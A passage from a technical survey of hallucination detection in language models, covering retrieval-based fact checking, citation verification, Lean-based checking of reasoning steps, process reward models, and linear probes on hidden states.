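Missing knowledge is the largest category, but all 37 cases come from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims whose evidence comes from web pages. The Wikipedia collection contained the evidence for every claim that had annotated evidence, so missing pages caused none of the 27 errors on those claims.

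Missing pages may not have caused even the 37 errors. Where at least one of the annotators' pages was missing, the checker judged 23 of 60 claims correctly (38%). Where the collection held every page, it judged 13 of 39 correctly (33%). If missing pages were the main problem, accuracy should have been higher in the second group. The samples are small, but they suggest that having a page in the collection helps little unless the search also delivers the relevant passage. The search gave the judge passages from every needed page for only six of those 39 claims.

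When the researchers instead supplied the annotators' written evidence, accuracy rose to 63% in the first group and 67% in the second. Some of that evidence stated the fact-checker's conclusion, so these figures are probably too high. Still, the experiment shows how much accuracy a checker can lose in going from a web page to a verdict.

More searching did not recover the loss. An agent that chose its own searches made about eight to eleven model calls per claim, compared with about one for a single search. The agent delivered complete evidence to the judge for 85 of 128 Wikipedia claims, while a single search did so for 109. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent was right 54.2% of the time and the single search 55.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment used a 9-billion-parameter model and fixed collections, so a stronger model searching the live web might do better.

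### Claims that no source can settle

Some failures occur when claims are extracted, before any search. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), FActScore and SAFE try to check every claim they extract, whereas VeriScore checks only those that outside evidence could verify. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted "My grandpa assembled a TV", which no website is likely to confirm, and "3.2 is a number", which needs no checking. Under the support rule, the first would count as a hallucination and the second would improve the model's score. SAFE also split one statement about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, so a single error could count several times. Annotators preferred VeriScore's list of claims in 334 of 360 comparisons.

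The number of checkable claims depends on the kind of text. In GPT-4's output, VeriScore extracted 2.31 claims per sentence from continuations of non-fiction books, but only 0.03 from short stories. To be checkable, a claim must also identify what it is about. Under the criteria in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a claim about "the war" is not verifiable if it doesn't specify which war. Searching a larger source can't fix this, but splitting the text into claims more carefully may, if the surrounding text names the war.

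Other claims depend on facts that change over time. Niwa and colleagues put 46% of their questions in this category, including one about whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app. An outdated page can mislead a checker on such questions, so the researchers attached a reference date to every label and supplied that date with the claim.

### When a real publication is missing from the index

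References should be easier to check, because a good index of publications is closer to complete than an encyclopedia. Chen, Quan and colleagues (*Where Fake Citations Are Made*, 2026) checked 108,000 computer science references that nine models had written from memory. They first looked up each reference in OpenAlex, an open index of research, using its DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) if it had one. Otherwise they searched by title and chose the best match by title, first author and year.

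This step can wrongly flag real work because OpenAlex may not have indexed a paper yet, or may list the published version when the model cited an earlier preprint. GPT-5.4-mini therefore searched the web for every reference that OpenAlex did not fully confirm, and could change the verdict. Two experts checked 200 of the final labels and agreed with 93% of them.

These results come from models that made many mistakes. When asked for 15 references at a time, even the best model got every detail right in only 8% of them, so a checker that flagged all its references would have been right 92% of the time. A second search matters much more for a careful researcher's bibliography. If 990 of 1,000 references are correct and the index lacks 3% of the correct ones, a checker that relies on the index alone wrongly flags about 30 references and correctly flags at most ten.

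### The costs of a wider source

A wider search covers more unreliable pages, and some may repeat the falsehood that the checker is meant to catch, especially if the model learned it from the web. Niwa and colleagues guarded against this by accepting evidence only from 1,397 approved domains, including those of government bodies, universities, newspapers and listed companies. They excluded blogs because it is often unclear who writes them and what editorial standards they follow, and they excluded two fact-checking sites because these might already contain the verdict.

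Models' errors also end up in published work. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found more than 100 invented citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. A checker that accepts any page mentioning a publication could treat one of those papers as evidence that the invented work exists.

Widening a source can still be worthwhile. Suppose, as in the previous section's example, that a model makes 900 true claims and 100 false ones, and that a perfect checker uses the support rule. At 70% coverage, it catches all 100 false claims but also flags 270 true ones. If a wider source raises coverage to 90%, but unreliable pages support ten of the false claims, the checker catches 90 false claims and flags only 90 true ones. Precision rises from 27% to 50%, but ten false claims now pass with a citation that appears to support them. For a medical question, that could be worse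 than the 180 extra false alarms from the narrower source.

A wider source can also make a judge too confident. Pavlíček and colleagues included 65 Wikipedia claims whose correct label was "not enough information". With the small collections, most of which held nothing on the subject, the checker gave that label to 49 of them. With all of Wikipedia, it gave that label to only 14, and nearly all its errors were definite verdicts. The researchers didn't examine whether the annotators had missed evidence that justified some of those verdicts. But if most were wrong, the judge was deciding claims from related pages that didn't settle them.

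### Reporting that a claim cannot be checked

A checker can report that it can't check a claim instead of forcing a verdict. Benchmarks differ in how they score this answer. The raters in *NewsBench* count ambiguous claims as true. In *Nomad* (2026), which evaluates AI-written research reports, a claim gets 0.25 points if none of its cited pages can be retrieved, on the grounds that a missing source doesn't contradict the claim.

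HaluCheck gives half a point for answering "uncertain". When there are only two possible answers, a model that knows its own chances of being right never gains by answering "uncertain", because it can expect at least half a point from choosing the likelier answer.

Some models choose that answer anyway. Qiu and colleagues also tested encyclopedia-style descriptions of things that don't exist. On the English descriptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" 93% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash did so 12% of the time and called the rest false. Judging from their scores, neither model accepted any of the invented descriptions. But this part of the test included no true descriptions of obscure things, so it can't show how often Flash would wrongly call one false.

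Some judges also overuse the label "not enough information". When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges identical evidence, this was the final verdict for between 8% and 38% of the claims that had a definite answer, depending on the judge. A user who sees only the label can't tell whether the claim is an opinion, the search failed, or the pages were relevant but inconclusive. The user might ignore the claim in the first case, search again in the second and ask an expert in the third, so the checker should report the reason along with the label.

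## Can checking facts catch an error of reasoning?

Looking up claims one at a time catches a reasoning error only when the source contradicts the conclusion. It misses the error if the conclusion is new or if the mistake lies in how the text joins true claims. The alternative is to test each step against the rules of logic or arithmetic. This needs no source, but it requires a faithful translation of the step into formal terms, and most everyday reasoning has no such translation.

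### Four correct dates and a wrong conclusion

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in 1867 and died in 1934. Albert Einstein was born in 1879 and died in 1955. So Curie lived longer than Einstein." A fact checker splits this into five atomic claims. Any encyclopedia confirms the four dates. The fifth claim is false, since Curie died at 66 and Einstein at 76, but articles about them are unlikely to compare their lifespans. If the source doesn't compare them, the checker labels the fifth claim "not enough evidence".

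Under the contradiction rule, the checker accepts the whole answer. Under the support rule, it flags the conclusion and scores the answer 80%. If we swap the two names in the last sentence, the conclusion becomes correct, but neither result changes. The source still doesn't state the conclusion, so the score is still 80%, and the checker still accepts the whole answer under the contradiction rule.

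A language model acting as the judge could catch the mistake by subtracting the dates. This requires reasoning from the evidence as well as matching a claim to a passage, and the judge's reasoning can also go wrong.

A calculator can easily correct a wrong calculation, such as 8 ÷ 2 = 3. An invalid inference can be harder to notice because its conclusion may be true. For example, the argument "Every prime number above 2 is odd, and 7 is odd, so 7 is prime" is invalid, because the same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that 9 is prime. But a source would support all three of its claims, so the answer passes under both rules.

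Splitting a text into atomic claims can also remove the faulty part. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) give the example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, and the false "because" appears in neither atomic claim. Chiang and Lee say that neither their measure nor earlier ones test such links. They measure a different failure, in which a model joins true facts about several people into one false life story.

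### One biography, two people

When asked about Dick Hanley, Llama-13b-chat wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. It had mixed up two men with that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Readers would think that one man died in his thirties. But each fact in the biography is supported by one of the two men's Wikipedia pages, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100%.

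To produce more such texts, Chiang and Lee took 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. Each name had 4.6 articles on average. For each name, a search returned five passages, which described about two different people on average. The models had to write a biography using only those passages.

Chiang and Lee's repair, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader without other knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and accepts only that page as evidence. All the facts about Hanley form one group, so either man's page can support them, but not both. Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models under both measures, and Chiang and Lee also built an automatic version:

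| Model | FActScore (human) | D-FActScore (human) | D-FActScore (automatic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 86.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 88.5 |

The corrected metric reverses the ranking of Llama and Tulu. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which FActScore rewards, while Tulu was better at telling people apart. The automatic version of the corrected metric ranks the models in the same order as the annotators but misses part of the problem. Llama's score falls by 16.4 points with human checking but only 8.9 with automatic checking.

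These figures don't show how often models confuse people in normal use, because Chiang and Lee chose the names for their ambiguity and the models are old. But the weakness in FActScore doesn't depend on the model. A wider source covers more people with the same name, so such mixtures can pass more easily. A wider source also makes the repair harder, because the checker must first work out which web pages describe the same person. D-FActScore still only looks facts up, so it wouldn't catch the error about Curie and Einstein.

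### Checking steps by rules

A rule-based checker takes the earlier lines of an argument as given and tests whether the next line follows. To check the step from 2x = 8 to x = 3, it divides both sides by 2, gets x = 4 and rejects the step. Gaps in a source's coverage don't affect this check. However, if an argument starts from a false date and every later step is valid, the checker will accept them all, so the premises still need a fact checker.

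The strictest checks use a proof language such as Lean. A person or a model writes a mathematical statement and its proof in that language, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the stated assumptions.

Lean can confirm results that no source contains. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991 and which concerns how sharply waves can focus and for how long. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the models produced the proof on 18 October and that OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. Mathematicians had proved only the two-dimensional case, in 2019. A fact checker searching the whole web on 18 October could not have found a source for the full theorem, so under the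 support rule it would have flagged a true statement as a hallucination.

A second result in the same announcement would have been even harder to fact-check. OpenAI's system disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems, and Lean verified that proof too. As 杨 notes, researchers had generally believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers relied on it. A fact checker might therefore have marked the system's correct claim as false.

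### Translating ordinary solutions into Lean

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, used Lean to check models' written solutions to school and college mathematics problems. In one problem, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the model concludes that the original price was $36. The method works as follows:

1. A language model splits the solution into steps.
2. GPT-4o writes a Lean theorem for each step that needs checking. The theorem's assumptions come from the problem and the earlier steps, and its conclusion is the step itself. For the shirt, the assumptions are that the sale price is 14.40 and that the sale price is 0.4 times the original price. The conclusion is that the original price is 36.
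3. Another model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, and Lean checks them.
4. Each step receives one of four labels: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved. A small neural network turns the sequence of labels into a score for the whole solution.

The researchers call this retrospective verification because it tests whether a step follows from what came before, not whether the solution is likely to succeed. In one large run, Llama 3.1's solutions contained 43,652 steps. GPT-4o produced valid Lean for 30,809 of them (71%), and the prover found proofs for 25,017 of those (81%).

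A "not proved" label is weak evidence of an error, because GPT-4o may have mistranslated the step or the prover may have run out of attempts. None of the four labels means that Lean has disproved a step. Proved steps came from solutions with a correct final answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for unproved steps. The method probably judges individual steps better than these figures suggest, since a solution can contain a correct step and go wrong later.

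Liu and colleagues then used the scores to choose the best of five solutions. On a set of 500 competition problems, Llama 3.1 got 49.1% right with a single attempt. Choosing by the Lean labels alone raised this to 55.1%, and the best of the trained judges reached 58.1%. Combining the two gave 60.0%. A perfect chooser would have reached 70.8%.

However, combining two trained judges without Lean gave 59.6%, so most of the gain over the best single judge may come from combining any two scores. Lean helped more with another model, DeepSeek-Math, where the full method reached 52.4% and the best pair of trained judges 50.1%. Using Lean also took roughly four to eight times as many model calls as a trained step judge. Automated provers have improved greatly since 2025, so they should now fail to prove fewer correct steps, but they still can't fix a wrong translation into Lean.

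### Judges trained on individual steps

A process reward model is a language model trained to score each written step of a solution. It can score the text without translating it into a formal language, but the score is only an estimate and doesn't prove that the step is correct.

How well a model checks reasoning steps depends on its training labels, which researchers often produce automatically. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how a language model continues the solution several times from a given step. The step's label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer, so if six of eight do, the label is 0.75.

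This measures whether the solution can still succeed, not whether the step is valid. If a model wrongly solves 2x + 3 = 11 as x = 3, it may substitute 3 back into the equation, get 9, and correct itself. The wrong step then gets a high label. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses this by having a language model mark a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it.

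*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) instead builds the training examples from known facts and rules. Each example pairs a correct chain of reasoning with one that contains a deliberate error, so the error's location is known. Suppose one rule is that rain makes the street wet. A faulty chain might reverse the rule and infer rain from a wet street, or it might apply the rule without first establishing that it rained. Other faulty chains use circular reasoning. A language model then rewrites both chains in plain English, avoiding words such as "unsupported" that would reveal the label. This method can produce exact labels for reasoning outside mathematics, although deliberate errors may differ from those that models make on their own.

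The usual test for a step judge is to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes judges that accept a flawed solution from those that detect an error but pick the wrong step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reports, citing two benchmarks from 2025, that the task remains difficult even for strong judges.

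### When the formal statement means something else

Lean guarantees that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that it has the same meaning as the original text. In the shirt problem, GPT-4o had to turn "60% off" into a factor of 0.4. Suppose a model had instead taken $14.40 to be 60% of the original price and answered $24. If the translation repeated that misreading, Lean would accept the wrong answer, because 0.6 × 24 is 14.40. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the formal statements in Safe with the original steps, it rated 18.6% of them as poor matches.

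Changing the order of two phrases can change the meaning of a statement. "Some whole number is larger than every other" is false, but "every whole number has a larger one" is true. If a translator confuses them, Lean can accept a proof of the true statement even though the model claimed the false one.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, measured how well automatic checks detect altered translations in 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements. Lean's check that a statement is well formed caught 41.2% of the altered translations, and a language model judge caught 63.3%. Their method generates related statements that should follow from the original or imply it, then tests whether the same relations hold for the translation. It caught 89.6% of the altered translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones.

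Another check, from *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), translates the formal version back into English, formalises it again and compares the two formal versions. Translations that failed this comparison changed the meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed. But a translation can still pass if the translator makes the same mistake both times.

People can often check the statement of a single theorem. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in early October 2026, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that the formal statement of one major result, about the Riemann zeta function, is only nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the function. A reader also has to notice which claims the formal statement covers. When OpenAI disproved the smooth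 four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December, Lean checked the construction of one counterexample, but the accompanying papers also state that infinitely many exist (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026).

Longer mathematical texts are harder to translate because a statement's meaning can depend on the surrounding material and on unwritten conventions, as *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) notes. Ordinary language is harder still. "x is positive" has an obvious formal version, x > 0, but *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that many sentences are ambiguous and may have no single formal counterpart.

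Even a clearly stated inference can be reasonable without being logically valid. "The street is wet, so it probably rained" is often sensible, but someone may have washed the street instead. A checker that accepted only valid inferences would reject this one, along with most others that people reasonably make every day. Adding the premise "streets get wet only when it rains" would make the argument valid, but that premise is false, and a checker needs knowledge of the world to detect that.

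## What does a probe on a single layer detect?

A single-layer probe detects whatever separates the correct answers in its training data from the hallucinated ones. On factual questions, this seems to be mainly a sign that the model is recalling something from its own training. Recalled answers are usually true, but a model can also recall a falsehood. A probe therefore catches most made-up answers about obscure subjects but misses many errors about familiar ones. The evidence in this section concerns false factual claims, though two of the datasets also contain replies that a given text does not support.

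### How to train a probe

Suppose someone wants a probe for Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers each. The work takes five steps:

1. Collect a few thousand answers. The model can write them itself, or a dataset can supply a correct and a wrong answer to each question for the model to read.
2. Run the model on each question with its answer and store one hidden state, such as the one for the answer's last token after layer 14.
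3. Label each answer 1 if it is hallucinated and 0 if it is correct, usually by comparing it with a reference answer.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the 4,096 numbers.
5. Test the result on answers left out of the fitting.

Because of step 3, a probe also needs an outside source, but only for its training examples. Once trained, it can score a claim that no source covers, such as the one about Marie Curie's cat.

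Logistic regression turns a hidden state h into a probability p that the answer is hallucinated:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights and b is a single number. To get w·h, the probe multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds the results. If hidden states had only two numbers, the weights might be 2 and −1, with b = −0.5. A hidden state of (1.2, 0.4) would then give 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, so p = 0.82. A hidden state of (0.3, 0.9) would give −0.8, so p = 0.31.

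Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²,

where y is the label and the sum runs over the training answers. The first part penalises confident mistakes. With p = 0.82, a hallucinated answer adds 0.20 to the total and a correct one adds 1.70. The second part, called regularisation, penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights and a few thousand examples can fit accidents of the training data that do not recur in new answers.

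The strength of a probe's signal depends on which token it reads. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names the capital of South Carolina in the sentence "It is Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education". Earlier work cited in the paper got the strongest signal from the tokens that carry the answer, here "Columbia", not from the end of the sentence.

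Researchers usually choose the layer by training a probe on each of several layers and keeping the probe that does best. When in use, that probe reads only its own layer.

### SAPLMA

The method goes back to *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), which introduced a probe called SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations). SAPLMA used a small neural network with three hidden layers instead of logistic regression. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell gave true and false statements to two models of about 7 billion parameters and trained a separate network on each of five layers. To check that the probe had not merely learned facts about particular topics, they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth. It classified 71% to 83% of statements correctly, depending on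 the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

The title overstates this result. A model isn't lying when it reads a false statement supplied by a researcher. Even if a classifier can separate such statements from true ones, the model may not use the same information when it answers.

SAPLMA is still a standard measure. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to model outputs, applies it to multiple-choice questions by scoring each option separately and picking the one SAPLMA rates most likely to be true. But SAPLMA's neural network now looks unnecessary. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, compared linear and neural probes on three models and four datasets, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) re-ran SAPLMA on altered versions of statements and concluded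 that signals like SAPLMA's rely on superficial resemblance.

### The distance between two averages

If a linear probe is enough to detect hallucinations, the difference between correct and hallucinated answers must have a simple shape. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured that shape in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They had the models read correct and hallucinated answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and from two sets of dialogue replies, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. They then stored the hidden state for the last token.

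They first averaged the hidden states of the correct answers, then those of the hallucinated answers. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of hidden states, which they call the mean shift:

δ = μ(hallucinated) − μ(correct).

A very simple detector scores an answer by how far its hidden state lies along δ and ignores everything else. Lee and colleagues compared it with detectors that use more of the hidden state, averaging over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

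| What the detector uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along δ only | 0.834 |
| δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| All directions, without regularisation | 0.928 |
| All directions, with regularisation | 0.952 |
| All directions except δ | 0.499 |

Position along δ alone therefore ranks a hallucinated answer above a correct one in about 83% of pairs, and the full regularised probe does so in about 95%. Without δ, the probe does no better than chance.

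The 0.499 sounds like a discovery, but for logistic regression it follows from the algebra. Removing δ from every hidden state gives the two groups the same average in the training data. Now set all the weights to zero, and set b so that p equals the share of hallucinated answers. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is then

n₁ × (μ − μ₁),

where n₁ is the number of hallucinated answers, μ₁ is their average hidden state and μ is the average over all answers. Equal averages make this slope zero. Since the loss has no other low point, the best weights are zero, every answer gets the same score, and AUROC is 0.5. The same would happen on any dataset.

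The two groups have the same average in every direction other than δ, so the gap between 0.834 and 0.952 needs explaining. The other directions help by cancelling noise. Suppose one number in the hidden state is high for hallucinations but also rises with the formality of the text, and a second number depends only on formality. The second number can't detect hallucinations on its own, but subtracting it from the first leaves a cleaner signal. Lee and colleagues tested a method that makes this kind of correction using an estimate of how the numbers vary together. It reached 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap.

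The signal is spread over many numbers in the hidden state, and there seems to be no small, fixed set of "hallucination neurons" that a probe has to use. A probe limited to 200 selected numbers, about 5% of the hidden state, still reached 0.933, and one that used 100 random numbers reached 0.840. Only four numbers ranked among the 20 most important in all five training splits.

The signal is also spread over neighbouring layers. The best layer was between 12 and 14 for Llama, depending on the dataset, between 14 and 16 for Mistral, and 18 for Qwen on all three datasets. But for Qwen on TruthfulQA, layers 17 to 21 each gave an AUROC above 0.93, compared with 0.943 for the best layer. This is expected because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Always reading the middle layer gave an average AUROC of 0.941, which is 0.011 below the best layer, while always reading the last layer gave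 0.918. On natural-language datasets, Aiersilan found the best layers in a similar band, from 13 to 18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral and from 19 to 25 of 28 for Qwen.

Larger models gave clearer signals. On TruthfulQA, the best layer's AUROC rose from 0.865 for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to 0.979 for Llama-3.1-70B. Lee and colleagues did not test anything larger, so the trend may not hold for today's strongest models.

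### A different direction for each dataset

The mean shift points in a different direction on each dataset. Lee and colleagues compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine between datasets averaged about 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of 83 degrees. That is higher than the cosine of about 0.013 expected for two random directions, but far too low for one dataset's direction to replace another's. A detector that scores FaithDial replies by their position along TruthfulQA's δ is therefore using a direction almost at right angles to FaithDial's own mean shift.

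This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a probe finds a general marker of truth inside the model. Lee and colleagues suggest that each type of hallucination has its own direction. Alternatively, the probe may learn quirks of each dataset, such as the wording of its false answers.

To decide between these explanations, they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories. The cosine between the two halves' directions was 0.85, about seven times as high as between datasets, and they take this as evidence for types of hallucination. But the same people wrote both halves in the same format, so quirks of the dataset would also produce a high cosine. A better test would compare directions for the same type of hallucination in two independently written datasets.

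Answer length can't explain the probes' results. A detector that used only length scored between 0.51 and 0.61, and correcting for length barely changed the probes' scores.

### An invented biography and a popular misconception

Even on a single dataset, a probe may detect something that usually accompanies truth rather than truth itself. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, propose that it detects recall. According to the earlier work they build on, a model recalls a fact in three stages. Early layers add information about the subject to the subject's tokens. Attention in the middle layers carries that information to the last token. The upper layers then extract the requested detail.

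Suppose a user asks about Brenda Johnston, an obscure person whom Cheang and colleagues use as an example, and the model writes that she was born in the city of Portland. The training data contained little or nothing about her, so the early layers add little information to the representation of her name. Attention then carries little information about her to the position where the model picks a city, and the choice depends mostly on the pattern "was born in the city of". Many cities are about equally likely. The hidden state resembles those from other guesses of this kind, so a probe trained on them will probably flag it.

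Suppose the model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", a common misconception, instead of "Canberra". The training data contains a lot about Australia, and much of it mentions Sydney. The early layers add this information, attention carries it forward, and the upper layers extract "Sydney" with high confidence. All three stages would work in much the same way if the model correctly named Sydney as Australia's largest city, so a probe that responds to recall would accept both answers.

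A fact checker has the opposite strengths here. Any encyclopedia refutes the claim about Sydney, but probably none mentions Brenda Johnston.

### Testing recall against truth

To test this account, Cheang and colleagues took 12,293 facts from Wikidata, each giving a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 completed prompts such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". The researchers blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. If the probabilities changed more for an error than for the average correct answer, the researchers classified the error as associated, meaning that it drew on what the model had learned about the subject. They classified all other errors as unassociated.

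Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. For each type of error, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers and tested them on 200 of each. The table compares the best probe for Llama with three detectors that do not read hidden states:

| Detector | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
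| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32%. The pattern was the same for Mistral, with an AUROC of 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.63 for associated errors.

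Page views, shown in the last row of the table, reflect only how famous the subject is, yet they detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probe does. A high AUROC on these errors is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects whether an answer is true. The probe may only be detecting that the model has little information about the person.

A detector's overall AUROC also depends on the mix of errors, because it is the average of the detector's AUROCs on the two types, weighted by how common each type is. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors. A detector that scored 0.69 on them and 0.93 on the rest would score 0.89 overall, which would barely reflect its weakness on associated errors.

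That share depends on how famous the subject is. For the least famous people, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated ones. For the most famous, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up 29% of all errors. People probably ask more about famous subjects than obscure ones, so a benchmark full of obscure names may overstate how well a probe works in practice.

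Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the contrast. The researchers selected associated errors because they drew heavily on the subject, so these errors had to resemble recall in at least that respect. The probe also used the last layer, which was not the best layer to probe in Lee and colleagues' tests, so a probe on a middle layer might do better. Even with this selection, though, the probe could use any other feature of the hidden state, and its highest score was 0.69.

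An AUROC of 0.69 is also clearly above chance, so the hidden state seems to hold some information about truth beyond recall. Cheang and colleagues claim in their subtitle only that internal states "mainly" reflect recall. They tested four kinds of fact about people, all in short completions.

Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.94 on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers imitate common human mistakes, much like the one about Sydney. This appears to contradict this account, but they gave the models answers from the dataset to read, and they limit their conclusions to such answers. A model that has learned the right answer might never produce the misconception itself. Cheang and colleagues tested mistakes that the models made themselves, which are the ones a hallucination detector has to catch.

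### How a strong association produces an error

A model can make an associated error even when it has learned what it needs for the right answer. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked a model to choose between the musicians Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The prompt described someone associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the act All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. According to the researchers, the record label has a stronger link with Clapton in the training data, and this link outweighed the condition that rules him out.

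The researchers tested the role of frequency by training three models further on invented facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. Some facts were true of both people in a pair, but the training text linked them to one person more often than to the other. The greater this imbalance, the more the models favoured the person linked to the fact more often. The effect appeared in all three models but was about ten times stronger in Ministral-3 than in Llama-3.2. Because the researchers controlled the frequencies, this is better evidence that frequency causes the effect than a correlation with page views is.

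It also suggests why these errors are hard for a probe to detect. Tong and colleagues found strong links behind both correct and wrong answers, which differed in whether the link outweighed the other evidence in the prompt.

### Verdicts that do not depend on the question

A probe's prediction of whether an answer is correct should depend on the question, since "Columbia" is the right answer only if the question asks for the capital of South Carolina, not Ohio. Luo and colleagues tested whether it does on 12 models and four question-answering datasets. They trained a probe on a given layer, then blocked attention from the key words of the question in every layer up to that one. They call the predictions that flipped question-anchored and those that stayed the same answer-anchored.

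They then removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's scores changed a great deal for the question-anchored cases but hardly at all for the answer-anchored ones, so there the probe must have relied on the answer's own text. This can be reasonable for a long answer, which may contain statements that can be checked on their own. For example, "Columbia houses the University of South Carolina" is true whatever the question was. But if the answer is a bare name, a probe that ignores the question can't be detecting whether the name is correct.

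The split between question-anchored and answer-anchored cases corresponds to how much the model has learned about the subject. Question-anchored cases involved more popular subjects than answer-anchored ones, and the models answered them correctly more often. This fits the finding by Cheang and colleagues that information about well-known subjects flows strongly through the model, while the model has little information to pass along about obscure ones.

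Another experiment shows that a probe can register a mismatch between question and answer. Luo and colleagues took correctly answered questions and replaced the subject with one from another question, so that the answer no longer fitted. The probe's output flipped much more often in question-anchored cases than in answer-anchored ones. But a random replacement also breaks the association between subject and answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probe detects false answers or unfamiliar pairings. If a question asks for a capital and the answer is "Sydney", changing the subject to "Australia" would be a harder test, because the pairing is familiar but the answer is wrong.

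The boundary between the groups is partly an artefact of the method, since a score near the threshold flips more easily than one far from it, but the distinction is still useful in practice. Luo and colleagues trained one probe for each group and used a third to estimate which group an answer belonged to. For Llama-3-8B, the average AUROC over the four datasets rose from 0.797 with one ordinary probe to 0.833. Combining two ordinary probes gave 0.809, so about a third of the gain came from using more than one probe. All these probes read the same single layer, so an ordinary probe had not used all the information there.

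### Errors that a model repeats

Some errors come back every time the model answers the question. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) calls these stubborn hallucinations, and sampling methods tend to miss them. Associated errors seem to behave this way, since agreement among samples in the table above separated them from correct answers much less well than it separated unassociated errors.

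Liew and colleagues isolated such cases by generating five answers to each question and keeping only the questions on which the answers agreed. They tested several detectors on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with three datasets. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread, had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.71. Two measures computed from hidden states without labels did about as well, at 0.58 to 0.76.

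Repeated errors were not always harder to detect. For Llama-3 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, semantic entropy scored 0.71 on the consistent answers and 0.69 on all answers. The researchers did not test trained probes such as SAPLMA and its successors, so their results show a weakness only in label-free measures of hidden states.

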